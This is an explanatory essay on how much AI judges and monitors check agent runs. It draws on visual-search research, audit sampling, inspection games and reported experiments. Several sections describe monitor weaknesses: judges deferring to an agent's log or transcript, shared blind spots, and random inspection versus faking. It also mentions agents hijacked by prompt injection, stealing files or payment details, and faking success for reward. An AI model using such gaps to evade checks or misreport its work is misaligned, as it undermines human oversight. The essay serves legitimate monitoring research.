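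Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, and only one improved detection. It interrupted the long stretches of rare targets with short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* points out that this also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues compared such bursts with single practice trials scattered through the work. Their 102 participants searched for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which had a target. In the experimental condition, each person also got 50 trials with feedback, either in one burst with a target in half of them, or scattered with a target in all of them. Both methods raised detection on the ordinary trials by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. People also took longer to answer "absent", averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

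In a later eye-tracking experiment, the scattered practice trials directed people's eyes towards items that looked like the practice targets. The trials did not change how many items people inspected or how much evidence they required, although the extra time suggests that they searched more. When people had to search for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the practice trials. Planted cases may therefore teach a searcher where to look without making the whole search more thorough, and may do little to help find faults that don't resemble them.

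### Fictional threats at airports

Airports already use planted cases in their daily work. Threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, bomb or other prohibited item to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake. Many countries require the method. A screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard may have to take more training.

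The projected threats make targets more frequent and provide feedback, much like Becker and colleagues' practice trials. This may help screeners find real threats, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Becker and colleagues note that airports have used the system mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance, and describe a direct benefit as a possibility. Real threats are so rare, and missed ones so hard to discover, that an airport can't easily compare how many its screeners miss with and without the system. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

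Even as a measuring tool, threat image projection has limits. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results for each screener and using a large library that represents the threats screeners have to find. An easy library would make every screener look competent. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, add that some projected images look artificial, so a screener might notice the editing rather than the threat. AI judges face the same difficulty with seeded cases, which contain a fault planted to test them.

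### After the first find

Finding something can also cut a search short. In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that they were more likely to miss an abnormality after finding another in the same image. They called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that the first find satisfied the radiologist, who then stopped looking. Cognitive scientists now prefer the term "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause. These misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error in radiology, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021).

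Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested the theory with pictures of forests that contained faint, see-through faces. Each of the 60 participants had half an hour for 60 pictures, and knew that a picture could have zero, one or two faces. The researchers placed one face where it stood out and another where it blended into the leaves. They also made copies of each picture with only one of the faces, and showed each participant one version. Participants found the camouflaged face 58.3% of the time when it was alone, but only 48.1% of the time when the obvious face was there too. Among 18 radiologists who did a shorter version, the rate fell from 68.5% to 50.0%.

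The online participants also stopped sooner when they had found the obvious face. They searched for an average of 12.8 seconds when they found it but missed the camouflaged face, not counting the time it took to report the find, compared with 16.5 seconds when they missed a camouflaged face that was alone. People who usually searched longer after a find caught more of the camouflaged faces, and the obvious face lowered their detection less. The correlation between search time after a find and this drop in detection was a modest −0.32, so early stopping is unlikely to be the whole cause.

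The mix of pictures gave participants some reason to stop early. A camouflaged face appeared in a third of the pictures with an obvious face and in half of those without one, so finding an obvious face was mild evidence that there was no camouflaged one. Participants did not know these proportions in advance, but they may have learned them during the experiment. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first.

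Earlier studies had cast doubt on early stopping. Berbaum and colleagues found that when an abnormality was added to chest X-rays, radiologists missed more of the original ones, even though they spent just as long on each X-ray. But total time can be misleading. In a later study of CT scans, which show the chest in many slices, total time also stayed about the same, although readers spent 9 seconds more on the slices with the added abnormality and 12 seconds less on the others.

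People can also miss a second target while they are still looking. After finding one target, they may look for others like it. In baggage experiments, people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first. People also found more second targets when the experimenters removed the first from the screen, which suggests that the first find takes up attention or memory. Adamo and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains all the results. Hollingworth and colleagues make a good case that early stopping matters when images are dense and time is short, as in much radiology work.

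Whether a second fault matters depends on what the judge has to decide. If any fault fails the work, a judge can stop after finding one, as in the earlier case of the slide without speaker notes. But a monitor may also have to say how bad the harm was, or list everything that needs repair. If it stops after the first fault, it could report a misplaced file and miss the leaked password. The danger is greater if the first thing it flags is a false alarm. Hollingworth and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who marks a harmless spot and misses the cancer elsewhere in the image.

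### Rules of thumb for having enough

Stopping a search before finding everything is often sensible. An efficient berry picker moves to the next bush when the current one yields less than the average for the field. Wolfe's review suggests that people may carry this habit into work where it does harm. For example, a radiologist who moved on from a scan because other scans were more rewarding would miss tumours.

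When people gather information for a decision, they seldom know the average yield, so they have to judge in some other way when they have enough. Glenn Browne, Mitzi Pitts and James Wetherbe (2007) studied how 115 people made this judgment while searching the web for a television, a map and a job. The study used five stopping rules from earlier research. The last column of the table gives one way each rule could end a search too soon.

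| Rule | The searcher stops when | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mental list | Every item on a list has an answer | The list leaves out something important |
| Magnitude threshold | There is a certain amount of information | Much of the information repeats itself |
| Difference threshold | The latest item adds almost nothing new | The searcher has been looking in the wrong place |
| Representational stability | The overall picture has stopped changing | The searcher interprets every new fact to fit the picture |
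| Single criterion | One decisive point has an answer | That point doesn't settle the question |

Someone buying a television can list the size, price and connections they need and stop searching when they have found all of them. A less structured task has no such list. Browne and colleagues expected the structure of a task to influence which rule people use to decide when to stop. In *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*, Gerhart and Windsor (2017) repeated the study with newer search technology. People used rules similar to those in the original study for the structured tasks but different ones for the poorly structured tasks, so the choice of rule for poorly structured tasks seems to depend on the tools as well as the task.

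None of the five rules depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone who always reads five reviews will read five whether they are choosing a kettle or a surgeon, unless they deliberately change the number. The difference threshold comes closest to estimating the value of another check, but it relies on what the last one contributed, so it can stop the search too early, like the one-step policy in the previous section. A single criterion works well for the patent adviser in that section, who needs only one earlier document to reject an application. It works badly for confirming that nothing is wrong, because one reassuring fact is rarely enough to prove that.

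### Premature closure in medicine

Doctors call it "premature closure" when someone reaches a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, studied 100 cases of diagnostic error gathered from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 patients died. The researchers examined the records and, where possible, interviewed the doctors. Mistakes in thinking contributed to 74% of the cases and problems in the organisation of care to 65%, and many cases had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause.

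This finding doesn't show how often premature closure leads to error, because every case in the study had already gone wrong. In many other cases, doctors settle on a first diagnosis that is correct, and nobody investigates those. Reviewers who know the right diagnosis may also see a neglected alternative more clearly than the doctor could have.

Unlike someone who quits a visual search, a doctor who commits premature closure may keep ordering tests. If those tests can only refine the favoured diagnosis, more of them won't reveal the mistake. An AI judge could make the same error by settling on "the files are in place" and repeatedly confirming it without checking whether they were the right files.

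### Do language models behave this way?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether language models show the prevalence effect or stop searching after a first find, so it is still a hypothesis that AI judges share these human habits.

The closest experiment tested models that list or locate several items in an image. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), telling models not to miss any items worked no better for any of three models than telling them neither to miss items nor to invent them. Having the same model look again was also of limited use, because it often repeated its mistake. When the models had to point at items in enlarged images, a second attempt by the same model caught 40% to 50% of the remaining errors, while a different model caught 68% to 78%. These results are relevant to reducing misses, but the experiment did not vary how rare the items were or test whether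 finding one item made a model more likely to miss another.

Automated detectors give worse results when faults are rare, but for a different reason. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that would score a random attacked run above a random sound one about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of runs, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The detector examined each run the same way whatever the prevalence, but false alerts outnumbered true ones because there were so many more sound runs to misjudge. But whoever reviews these alerts is searching for rare targets, since only about 8% of the alerts are real.

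Chun and Wolfe's moving threshold also requires a memory of earlier cases. A judge that starts each case afresh has no such memory, so a long series of sound runs can't make it stop searching sooner, as it can with a person. The judge could still have a fixed expectation that faults are rare, either from training on mostly sound work or from a prompt that says so. A judge that reviews many runs in a single conversation does have earlier cases in view, and it might check less as the clean results accumulate. Stopping after finding one fault doesn't require memory of earlier cases, so even a judge that sees only one run could do it.

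## How do auditors decide how much to examine?

Financial auditors have to plan how much they will examine, and may later have to defend the plan to a regulator. An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to matter to investors. A big company records millions of transactions, so the auditor usually tests a sample. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies, and its sampling rules are in *AS 2315*. Many other countries use an international standard, ISA 530. The UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes the British edition, *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)*.

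### The audit risk model

Auditors first choose how much risk they will accept of leaving a material misstatement undetected. They treat this audit risk (AR) as the product of three other risks:

$$\text{AR}=\text{IR}\times\text{CR}\times\text{DR}$$

Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that a misstatement arises, before considering the company's safeguards. Control risk (CR) is the chance that those safeguards, such as a second signature on large payments, fail to stop or catch it. Detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. The auditor can only estimate inherent risk and control risk, but can lower detection risk by testing more.

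Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, and estimates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. The allowable detection risk is then:

$$\text{DR}=\frac{0.05}{0.8\times0.5}=0.125$$

The auditor can accept a 12.5% chance that the tests miss a misstatement. If the company had no working controls, that limit would fall to 6.25%, and the auditor would have to test more. An auditor who wrongly trusts useless controls runs a risk of $0.8\times1\times0.125$, or 10%, which is twice the intended risk.

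*AS 2315* splits detection risk into the risk that broad plausibility checks, such as comparing this year's profit margin with last year's, miss a misstatement and the risk that detailed tests of individual items miss it too. Suppose inherent risk is 100%, control risk is 30% and the plausibility checks would miss 10% of misstatements. The risk of an undetected misstatement is then 3% before any detailed testing, which is below the 5% target, so the auditor may not need detailed tests. If there are no useful controls or plausibility checks, the detailed tests alone have to bring the risk down to 5%.

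The cost of a test and the harm from a mistake determined when the monitor in the second section should stop. The model doesn't include either one directly, but they affect the choice of target. The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong conclusion. It also warns that the model leaves out some factors. The percentages are judgments, so an auditor who is short of time can choose ones that require less work.

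### From risk to sample size

In the simplest kind of test, every item is either faulty or sound. The auditor wants to find at least one faulty item if a share $p$ of the population is faulty. A randomly chosen item is sound with probability $1-p$, so in a large population the chance that $n$ items are all sound is $(1-p)^n$. This should be no higher than the allowable risk $\beta$:

$$(1-p)^n\le\beta$$

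Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives the sample size:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If 5% of items are faulty and the auditor wants 95% confidence of finding at least one, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs to examine 59 items. If 1% are faulty, the formula gives 298.1, so the auditor needs to examine 299. The last column of the table uses the detection risk from the example above.

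| Share of items with a fault | Items needed, 5% risk of missing all | Items needed, 12.5% risk |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | 41 |
| 1% | 299 | 207 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,079 |
| 0.02% | 14,978 | 10,397 |

The size of the population hardly affects how many items auditors need to examine, unless the population is very small. A sample of 299 gives about the same assurance for ten thousand items as for ten million, so a rule such as "examine 1% of everything" will select too many items from a large population and too few from a small one.

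An example in *AS 2315* is close to the first row. If the auditor can tolerate a 5% rate of departures from a control, the risk that the true rate is higher may be acceptably low when a sample of 60 items contains no departures, but unacceptably high when it contains two or more. The arithmetic supports this, since at a true rate of 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no departures 4.6% of the time and two or fewer 42% of the time.

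An auditor who finds one fault might want to enlarge the sample in the hope of a better result. If the fault rate is 5%, an auditor who tests 59 items and accepts only if all are sound has about a 5% risk of accepting the population. A plan that allows one fault from the start needs 93 items for the same risk. If the auditor instead tests 59, extends the sample to 93 after finding a fault, and accepts if there is still only one, the risk rises to about 7.5% because the population can pass at either stage. Wald's sequential tests avoid this problem by setting the limits for accepting or rejecting at every stage in advance.

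A clean sample supports a conclusion about the population but reveals little about any particular item outside the sample. If an auditor checks 299 of 100,000 agent runs and finds them all harmless, nearly 1,000 harmful runs could still be among the rest. Sampling may be enough to estimate how often a monitor fails, but each run needs its own verdict when a single leaked password would do serious damage.

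### Errors that a larger sample won't find

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every fault in the items examined. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, a 1% fault rate is effectively 0.8%, and the sample has to grow from 299 items to 373. If the test cannot reveal the fault, examining more items does not help.

Auditors call this non-sampling risk. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor asks a company's customers to confirm the debts that the company has recorded. Even contacting every customer on the list can't be relied on to find debts that the company left out. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the shipping documents, and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts.

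An AI judge that checks only the claims in an agent's transcript has the same weakness. To find an action that the transcript omits, it would have to start from the files or system logs and work back to the transcript.

### Sampling in proportion to value

Auditors examine some items individually because an error in any one of them could be material. For the rest, they often give larger items a higher chance of selection. The FRC's standard describes one way to do this, which is to sample individual units of money rather than invoices or accounts.

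Suppose customers owe a company $1 million. One owes $100,000 and 900 others owe $1,000 each. An ordinary random sample of 50 customers would include the one with the largest debt only about one time in 18. The auditor could instead pick a random dollar among the first 20,000, then every 20,000th dollar after it, and examine the debts that contain them. Five of the 50 chosen dollars would fall in the largest debt, so the auditor would be certain to examine it. Each small debt would still have a 5% chance of being examined.

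The method is good at finding debts that a company has exaggerated, because exaggeration makes them more likely to be chosen, but it is bad at finding debts recorded as too small and never selects one recorded as zero. A monitor could similarly examine agent runs in proportion to the damage they could do, giving more attention to those with access to payments or passwords. It would need a measure of possible damage that the agent can't lower by describing its work as routine.

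### When a sample turns up an error

Under the FRC's standard, an auditor who finds an error must investigate its nature and cause and consider how it affects other parts of the audit. If several errors share a feature, such as the same branch or month, the auditor may decide to examine every item with that feature. An error that looks deliberate may indicate fraud, which calls for a wider investigation than an honest mistake does.

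The auditor must also estimate how much error the rest of the population contains. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor tests 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the population, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. Correcting only the $3,000 would leave most of the likely error in the accounts. If the projection is close to the largest error the auditor can tolerate, the actual error may well exceed that limit, because the untested items may contain proportionally more error than the sample.

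The British standard lets an auditor treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", and the auditor must do extra work to become highly certain that the rest of the population isn't affected. These rules often make finding an error a reason to search more, whereas the radiologists described in the previous section tended to search less after a first find.

If the documents for a sampled payment are missing and no suitable alternative test is available, the auditor must treat the payment as an error. AI judges can't safely use this rule without adapting it. A company is responsible for keeping its invoices, but a judge may fail to find a setting only because it opened the wrong menu.

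### When the other side adapts

Sampling formulas assume that faults stay where they are while the auditor looks for them. A dishonest employee who knows that auditors examine only invoices above $10,000 will submit fake ones for $9,900. Choosing the items at random removes this opportunity and lets auditors calculate how much inspection would deter a violation.

Suppose a violation gains 1 if nobody detects it and loses 9 if an inspector catches it, while honest behaviour earns nothing extra. If inspectors examine a share $q$ of cases and recognise every violation they examine, the expected gain from a violation is:

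$$(1-q)\times1-q\times9=1-10q$$

This falls to zero when $q$ is 10%, so at any higher rate the violator should expect to lose. The inspector can deter violations without catching most of them, as long as each one is risky enough. If an inspection recognises only half of the violations it examines, the necessary rate doubles to 20%. But if the violator knows that the inspector examines every tenth case, the inspection rate is still 10% and nothing deters violations in the other nine.

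The inspector has an incentive problem too. Suppose the inspector loses 1 by inspecting a case and 50 from an undetected violation, while a detected violation does no further damage. If everyone is honest, inspecting seems wasteful, but if the inspector stops, violating becomes worthwhile again. When neither side can commit to a plan, in equilibrium the inspector examines 10% of cases and the other party violates in 2%. At that violation rate, the inspector loses an average of 1 per case whether it inspects or not, since skipping an inspection has an expected loss of $0.02\times50=1$.

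An inspector does far better by making a binding promise to inspect at random, at a rate just above 10%. This removes the reason to violate, and the inspector loses only about 0.1 per case. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir analyse this advantage of commitment in *Inspection Games* (2002). The rate is hard to keep up because almost every inspection finds nothing. Software can do so more easily than a person can, so random deep reviews suit monitoring systems well.

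For an AI agent in training, reward replaces both the gain and the fine. Under VeriCUA's all-or-nothing reward, described in the first section, an agent that can't do its task loses nothing by faking success. If uninspected fakes pass, faking has a positive expected reward at any inspection rate below 100%. Random inspection would deter faking only if a detected fake earned less reward than an honest failure.

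### Why auditors check less than they planned

Even with a good plan, auditors may not do all the planned work. "Premature sign-off" means recording an audit step as complete without finishing it or noting what is missing. Audit firms give each part of an audit a time budget and often judge staff by whether they keep to it. An auditor who is running late can ask for more time, work extra hours without recording them, or skip some of the checks. Unrecorded hours make a budget that is too tight look realistic, so next year's team may get the same one.

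David Otley and Bernard Pierce (1996), in *Auditor Time Budget Pressure*, surveyed audit seniors, who run the day-to-day work, at three of the six largest firms in Ireland. They found that seniors signed off steps before finishing them, and did similar things, often enough to cause serious concern. This behaviour was more common where seniors thought their time budgets were harder to meet. Paul Coram, Juliana Ng and David Woodliff (2003) surveyed Australian auditors, and nearly two-thirds admitted they had sometimes cut corners in ways that reduced audit quality. Pierce and Breda Sweeney (2004) again linked such behaviour at large Irish firms to time pressure, and also to how firms evaluated their staff. These surveys rely on people to report their own misconduct, so they may understate it. They also can't show how often a skipped step would have revealed an error.

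Supervisors can discourage checking without meaning to. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Joseph Brazel and colleagues (2016) asked supervisors to evaluate an auditor who had noticed something suspicious and done costly extra work to investigate it. The decision to investigate was equally reasonable in every version of the case, but supervisors gave the auditor lower marks when the investigation found no misstatement than when it found one.

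A check can be worth making even if it finds nothing. The monitor's first check in the second section was well worthwhile, although it found nothing wrong in about 96% of runs. A supervisor who rewarded only discoveries would have marked the monitor down in nearly every run. Auditors who expect such treatment have good reason to accept the client's first explanation. Training could teach an AI judge to do the same if it penalized every tool call and gave credit only for faults found.

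### What inspections of auditors find

The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits each year and publishes the cases in which the auditor gave an opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it. It calls these Part I.A deficiencies. An audit can be deficient even if the accounts turn out to be right, so the deficiency rate is close to a measure of under-investigation.

The latest figures come from inspections of parts of 780 audits and appear in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The "global networks" in the table are the international groups that the largest firms belong to.

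| Firms inspected | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, United States | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, over 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because it considers them risky, adds some at random, and gives firms no say in the choice (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*; PCAOB, *2026 Inspection Procedures*). This suits an inspector looking for bad audits, but it means that the rates, including the 23%, don't apply to audits in general.

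The rates also don't show how many accounts were wrong. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview the team, but they have no direct access to the company's management or books. They are much like an AI judge that reads a transcript and can't query the database. They can often tell that an auditor lacked evidence without knowing whether the accounts contain a material error. They may also miss a false sign-off if the file looks complete. Under the inspection procedures, a report should not be read as a "balanced report card".

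The fall in rates from 2024 to 2025 is hard to interpret, because rates would fall if audits improved, if inspectors became more lenient or if inspectors chose less risky audits. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an essay on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, because the government has replaced most of the board and cut its budget and staff. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Rates also fell at most of the smaller firms, which fits either a general improvement or general leniency, but not favouritism towards the Big Four alone.

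A better test would have inspectors re-examine a fixed set of old audits each year without knowing the earlier results. If they found fewer deficiencies in the same files, their standard must have changed. People might remember the files, but an AI judge can review them each time with no memory of earlier reviews, so developers could use this method to tell whether agents have improved or the judge has become more lenient.

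### How far the comparison with AI judges goes

Auditors and AI judges both have to divide limited effort among cases that differ in risk. The audit model's main lesson for both is that how much to check should depend on what other safeguards would already have caught. But multiplying the risks, as the model does, is valid only if each risk is the chance of missing a fault that got past the earlier safeguards. Auditors can easily get this wrong, and the mistake is more tempting with AI systems.

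Suppose one AI model does the work, a copy reviews it and another copy acts as the final judge. A designer finds that the judge misses 12.5% of ordinary faults and, using that figure in the example at the start of this section, calculates a risk of 5%. But if the judge shares the reviewer's blind spots and misses everything the reviewer missed, the risk is $0.8\times0.5\times1=40\%$. Adding more copies with the same blind spots wouldn't reduce it. Human auditors also share training and habits, but their mistakes aren't identical, as copies' mistakes can be.

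Auditors also have more to lose than AI judges. The PCAOB imposed $17.6 million in penalties in audit cases in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026), and investors can sue an audit firm. An AI judge has no legal liability and no licence to lose. The company that deploys it may face consequences, but these influence the judge only if the company builds them into the judge's training, instructions or harness.

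In other ways, an AI judge is easier to supervise. The harness can record every tool call, so anyone who compares the judge's verdict with the log can see whether it claimed a check it never made. Re-examining its work is also far cheaper than repeating a human audit. If the developer has saved the environment state, a second judge can review the cases the first one passed, with a larger budget and without knowing the earlier verdict.

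An auditor tests 59 invoices because testing them all would cost too much. Examining AI runs is cheaper, so a developer may be able to check every run at least briefly, which weakens the usual case for sampling. The harder choice is then how deeply to examine each run. A brief check of every run removes sampling risk, but there is still a non-sampling risk that the check is too shallow to reveal a fault.

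## Does reading the agent's own account make a judge check less?

A judge with tools usually also gets the agent's transcript. The transcript can help the judge decide where to look, but the agent's description of its own work can also make checking seem unnecessary. Setia and colleagues tested this by giving a judge the transcript, the tools or both.

### Three kinds of access

The researchers kept the judge's model, definition of harm and reasoning setting the same, and varied only what it could see. The transcript judge read the user's request, the agent's actions and its final message, and gave a verdict without checking anything. The state judge had read-only tools for examining the environment but no transcript. Software removed the transcript before this judge began, so the researchers didn't have to rely on telling it to ignore the transcript. The combined judge had both the tools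 and the transcript.

The judges reviewed runs from three test sets. The computer-use set has 150 recorded desktop sessions, with human labels for harm. In some sessions the user asks for something harmful, in others text on the screen hijacks the agent (prompt injection), and in others the agent makes a damaging mistake. The file set has 45 runs by an agent with a command line, and in 44 of them the agent does harm, such as stealing files or recording keystrokes. The browser set has 75 runs, 22 of them harmful, for instance because the agent stole payment-card details. The main judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and GPT-4.1 also reviewed half of the computer-use set.

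### Half as many calls

On the computer-use set, the state judge averaged 24.1 tool calls per session and the combined judge averaged 12.6. Calls that gathered evidence fell from 18.5 to 7.4, while other calls, such as those for planning and recording findings, hardly changed. Both judges reviewed the same 150 sessions, and the drop is far too consistent to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop, from 25.7 calls as the state judge to 14.9 as the combined judge.

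The budget can't explain the difference, because both judges had the same limits. The combined judge ended all 150 reviews itself and never made more than 24 calls. The state judge made as many as 43 calls and reached a limit in five sessions.

Two details of the set-up may exaggerate the drop. The combined judge had a tool that could return the agent's reasoning, its code and the screen in a single call, whereas the state judge's closest equivalent returned only the screen. The state judge's instructions included the line "Judge from what happened, not from any account of it", which may have encouraged it to look further.

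In the other two test sets, the state judge and the combined judge had the same tools, and the drop was smaller. The state judge averaged 9.8 steps in the browser and the combined judge 7.3. In the file set, the averages were 5.8 and 5.0. Some of the state judge's extra steps in the browser were useless, since 18 of its reviews ended because it kept repeating the same call. Even so, the drop in effort is the experiment's best-supported result, because it appeared in all three sets and with both models, although its size varied a lot.

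### What happened to the verdicts

The table shows how many harms each judge found. The last column counts a harm as found if either the transcript judge or the state judge reported it.

| Test set | Transcript judge | State judge | Combined judge | Union |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer use (61 harms) | 41 (67%) | 39 (64%) | 42 (69%) | 47 (77%) |
| Files (44 harms) | 30 (68%) | 39 (89%) | 40 (91%) | 41 (93%) |
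| Browser (22 harms) | 5 (23%) | 21 (95%) | 20 (91%) | 21 (95%) |

The union found one more harm than the combined judge in the file set and one more in the browser set, which is too little to show that the union is better. In the file set, the extra harm came from a run on which the combined judge gave no verdict. Each approach found the harm in 40 of the other 43 harmful runs.

The gap was larger on the computer-use set, where the union found five more harms than the combined judge. On 86 harmless sessions, the transcript judge raised 6 false alarms, the state judge and the combined judge raised 14 each, and the union raised 15. But the union has two chances to notice each harm, so running the combined judge twice might also find more harms than running it once. Setia and colleagues did not repeat any reviews to see how much the verdicts varied. With GPT-4.1, the union found 25 of 30 harms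 and raised 8 false alarms, while the combined judge found 23 and raised 6.

The combined judge's lighter checking did not make it worse than the state judge overall. On the computer-use set, it missed 19 harms and the state judge missed 22. The abstract's statement that the combined judge missed more harms is true only for the browser, where it missed two and the state judge missed one. With GPT-4.1, the combined judge found 23 of the 30 harms and the state judge found 18, though a gap of this size could be due to chance.

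The transcript judge did slightly better than the state judge on the computer-use set, mainly because it caught all 12 successful prompt injections, while the state judge caught nine. As the first section explained, some of the harms in that set consisted of following an instruction and left no trace on the machine. The comparison also favoured the transcript judge because the people who labelled the sessions had worked from the transcripts, and this judge also received a description of the final screen.

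The transcript was much less useful in the browser. A typed command usually shows what it will do, but a click often doesn't. In one run, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The transcript showed the agent entering a card but not that it had replaced the saved one, so the transcript judge saw no harm.

In the browser, the state judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 runs, all of them harmless, compared with 19 for the combined judge and none for the transcript judge. On the computer-use set, it cost about 3.6 cents per session, 1.7 times as much as the combined judge. The union costs even more because it also needs the transcript judge's verdict.

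### When a judge believes the log over the video

An agent's account can also change a verdict when the judge has nothing left to check. *Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026) tested judges of AI-generated video. Each clip was supposed to show two events, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it. In 59 of the 109 clips, the second event never happened. The judges saw 16 frames from each clip and had to say whether the second event happened.

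Three open-weight Qwen models wrongly accepted 7% to 19% of the clips with a missing event when they were given no text. Xu then added a log from the video-making agent, which recorded a successful run of the video tool and a check that had found both events. With this log, the same models accepted 78% to 90% of those clips. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, went from 7% to 83%, so larger size did not prevent the effect. A log that named a different second event had the opposite effect, and the largest model rejected every correct clip.

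The log hardly affected the closed models that Xu tested. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted 12% of the clips without the log and 14% with it. The error rates of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did not change, although Xu tested them on fewer clips, and Claude Opus 5 saw only ten in which the event was missing. The closed models were not much better than the open ones at judging the frames alone, so Xu suspects that they had learned to give logs less weight.

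Xu offers a simple model of why a log can matter so much. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds that the judge would accept the clip from the frames alone, and $w$ the push from the text. The chance that it accepts is then:

$$P(\text{accept})=\sigma(\ell+w)$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability. Suppose a log raises the chance from 19% to 90%, which is a push of about 3.6. The same push would raise a chance of 0.1% to only about 4%. A supportive log should therefore do most damage when the frames are ambiguous. This fits a second test on real videos, where the frames clearly showed a different action and a supportive log misled the judges much less often. But the model doesn't easily explain why a contradictory log made them reject most of the correct real videos, which they had accepted confidently without it.

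Telling the open models to use only the frames helped, but they still accepted 41% to 63% of the clips with a missing event. Even a log containing only the plan and a message that the video tool had succeeded could mislead them. With that log, the 8-billion-parameter model accepted 72% of 36 failed clips and the 32-billion-parameter model accepted 25%. When Xu added the smaller model's verdict to the log, the larger model's rate rose to 69% because it repeated most of the smaller model's mistakes.

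The experiment shows that some judges trust a log over evidence in front of them, and more checks might not help those judges. It doesn't show that a log makes a judge check less, because these judges had no tools and already had the relevant frames.

### Why the judge makes fewer checks

The drop in calls that Setia and colleagues found has several possible explanations. The judge may find answers to its questions in the account and see no need to check further, much as a radiologist may stop searching after finding one abnormality. The judge may anchor on the account, meaning that it starts from the agent's version of events and doesn't move far enough from it. Reading a long transcript may use up attention that the judge would otherwise give to checking. Or the account may be informative enough that the judge is right to check less.

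Across the three sets, the combined judge found 31 harms that the transcript judge missed, so it did not simply adopt the agent's account. The account may still have anchored it somewhat. In one run described in the first section, the judge found the harm without the transcript but reported none with it. However, the combined judge missed only six harms that the state judge found, and it found ten that the state judge missed.

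Other experiments show that anchoring can change a verdict without reducing the number of checks. Brown and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts that their misleading notes had caused and attributed only 23% of them to a shortened search (11% for the two Claude judges). More often, the judge found the right facts and then deferred to the note.

The judges also seem to partly discount what an agent says. In another test, Brown and colleagues asked a judge which kinds of error a failed run contained, and planted a note saying the run contained all of them. The judge added 77% of the kinds it had previously left out when the note was in its instructions, but 43% when the note appeared as one of the agent's own messages. Reassuring wording may also sway judges that read transcripts, but Setia and colleagues' test was too small to tell.

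An agent's own summary doesn't always mislead judges. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) asked three judges whether code changes from 21 agents across 100 tasks had fixed the reported problem, and randomly varied whether the judges also saw the agent's final message. Li expected the message to make judges accept more failed fixes, but found no evidence of this for any of them. The judges had no tools, so this experiment doesn't measure checking effort either.

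Testing whether a transcript uses up a judge's attention is harder. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a plausible one. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanation mostly made them more likely to accept any answer. Generic filler made them slightly less likely to accept an answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much less likely to, so extra text alone doesn't account for the effect in that experiment. But the judges had no tools, and an agent's transcript can be far longer than an explanation of one answer.

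Setia and colleagues' records give some support to the idea that the judge found answers to its questions in the agent's account. With DeepSeek, the combined judge made only about half as many calls as the state judge but recorded nearly as many findings per session, 3.2 against 3.5. With GPT-4.1, the combined judge recorded more findings, 4.5 against 3.8. A judge whose attention had run out would probably have settled fewer questions. These counts don't show whether the judge based each finding on a check of the environment or on the agent's word.

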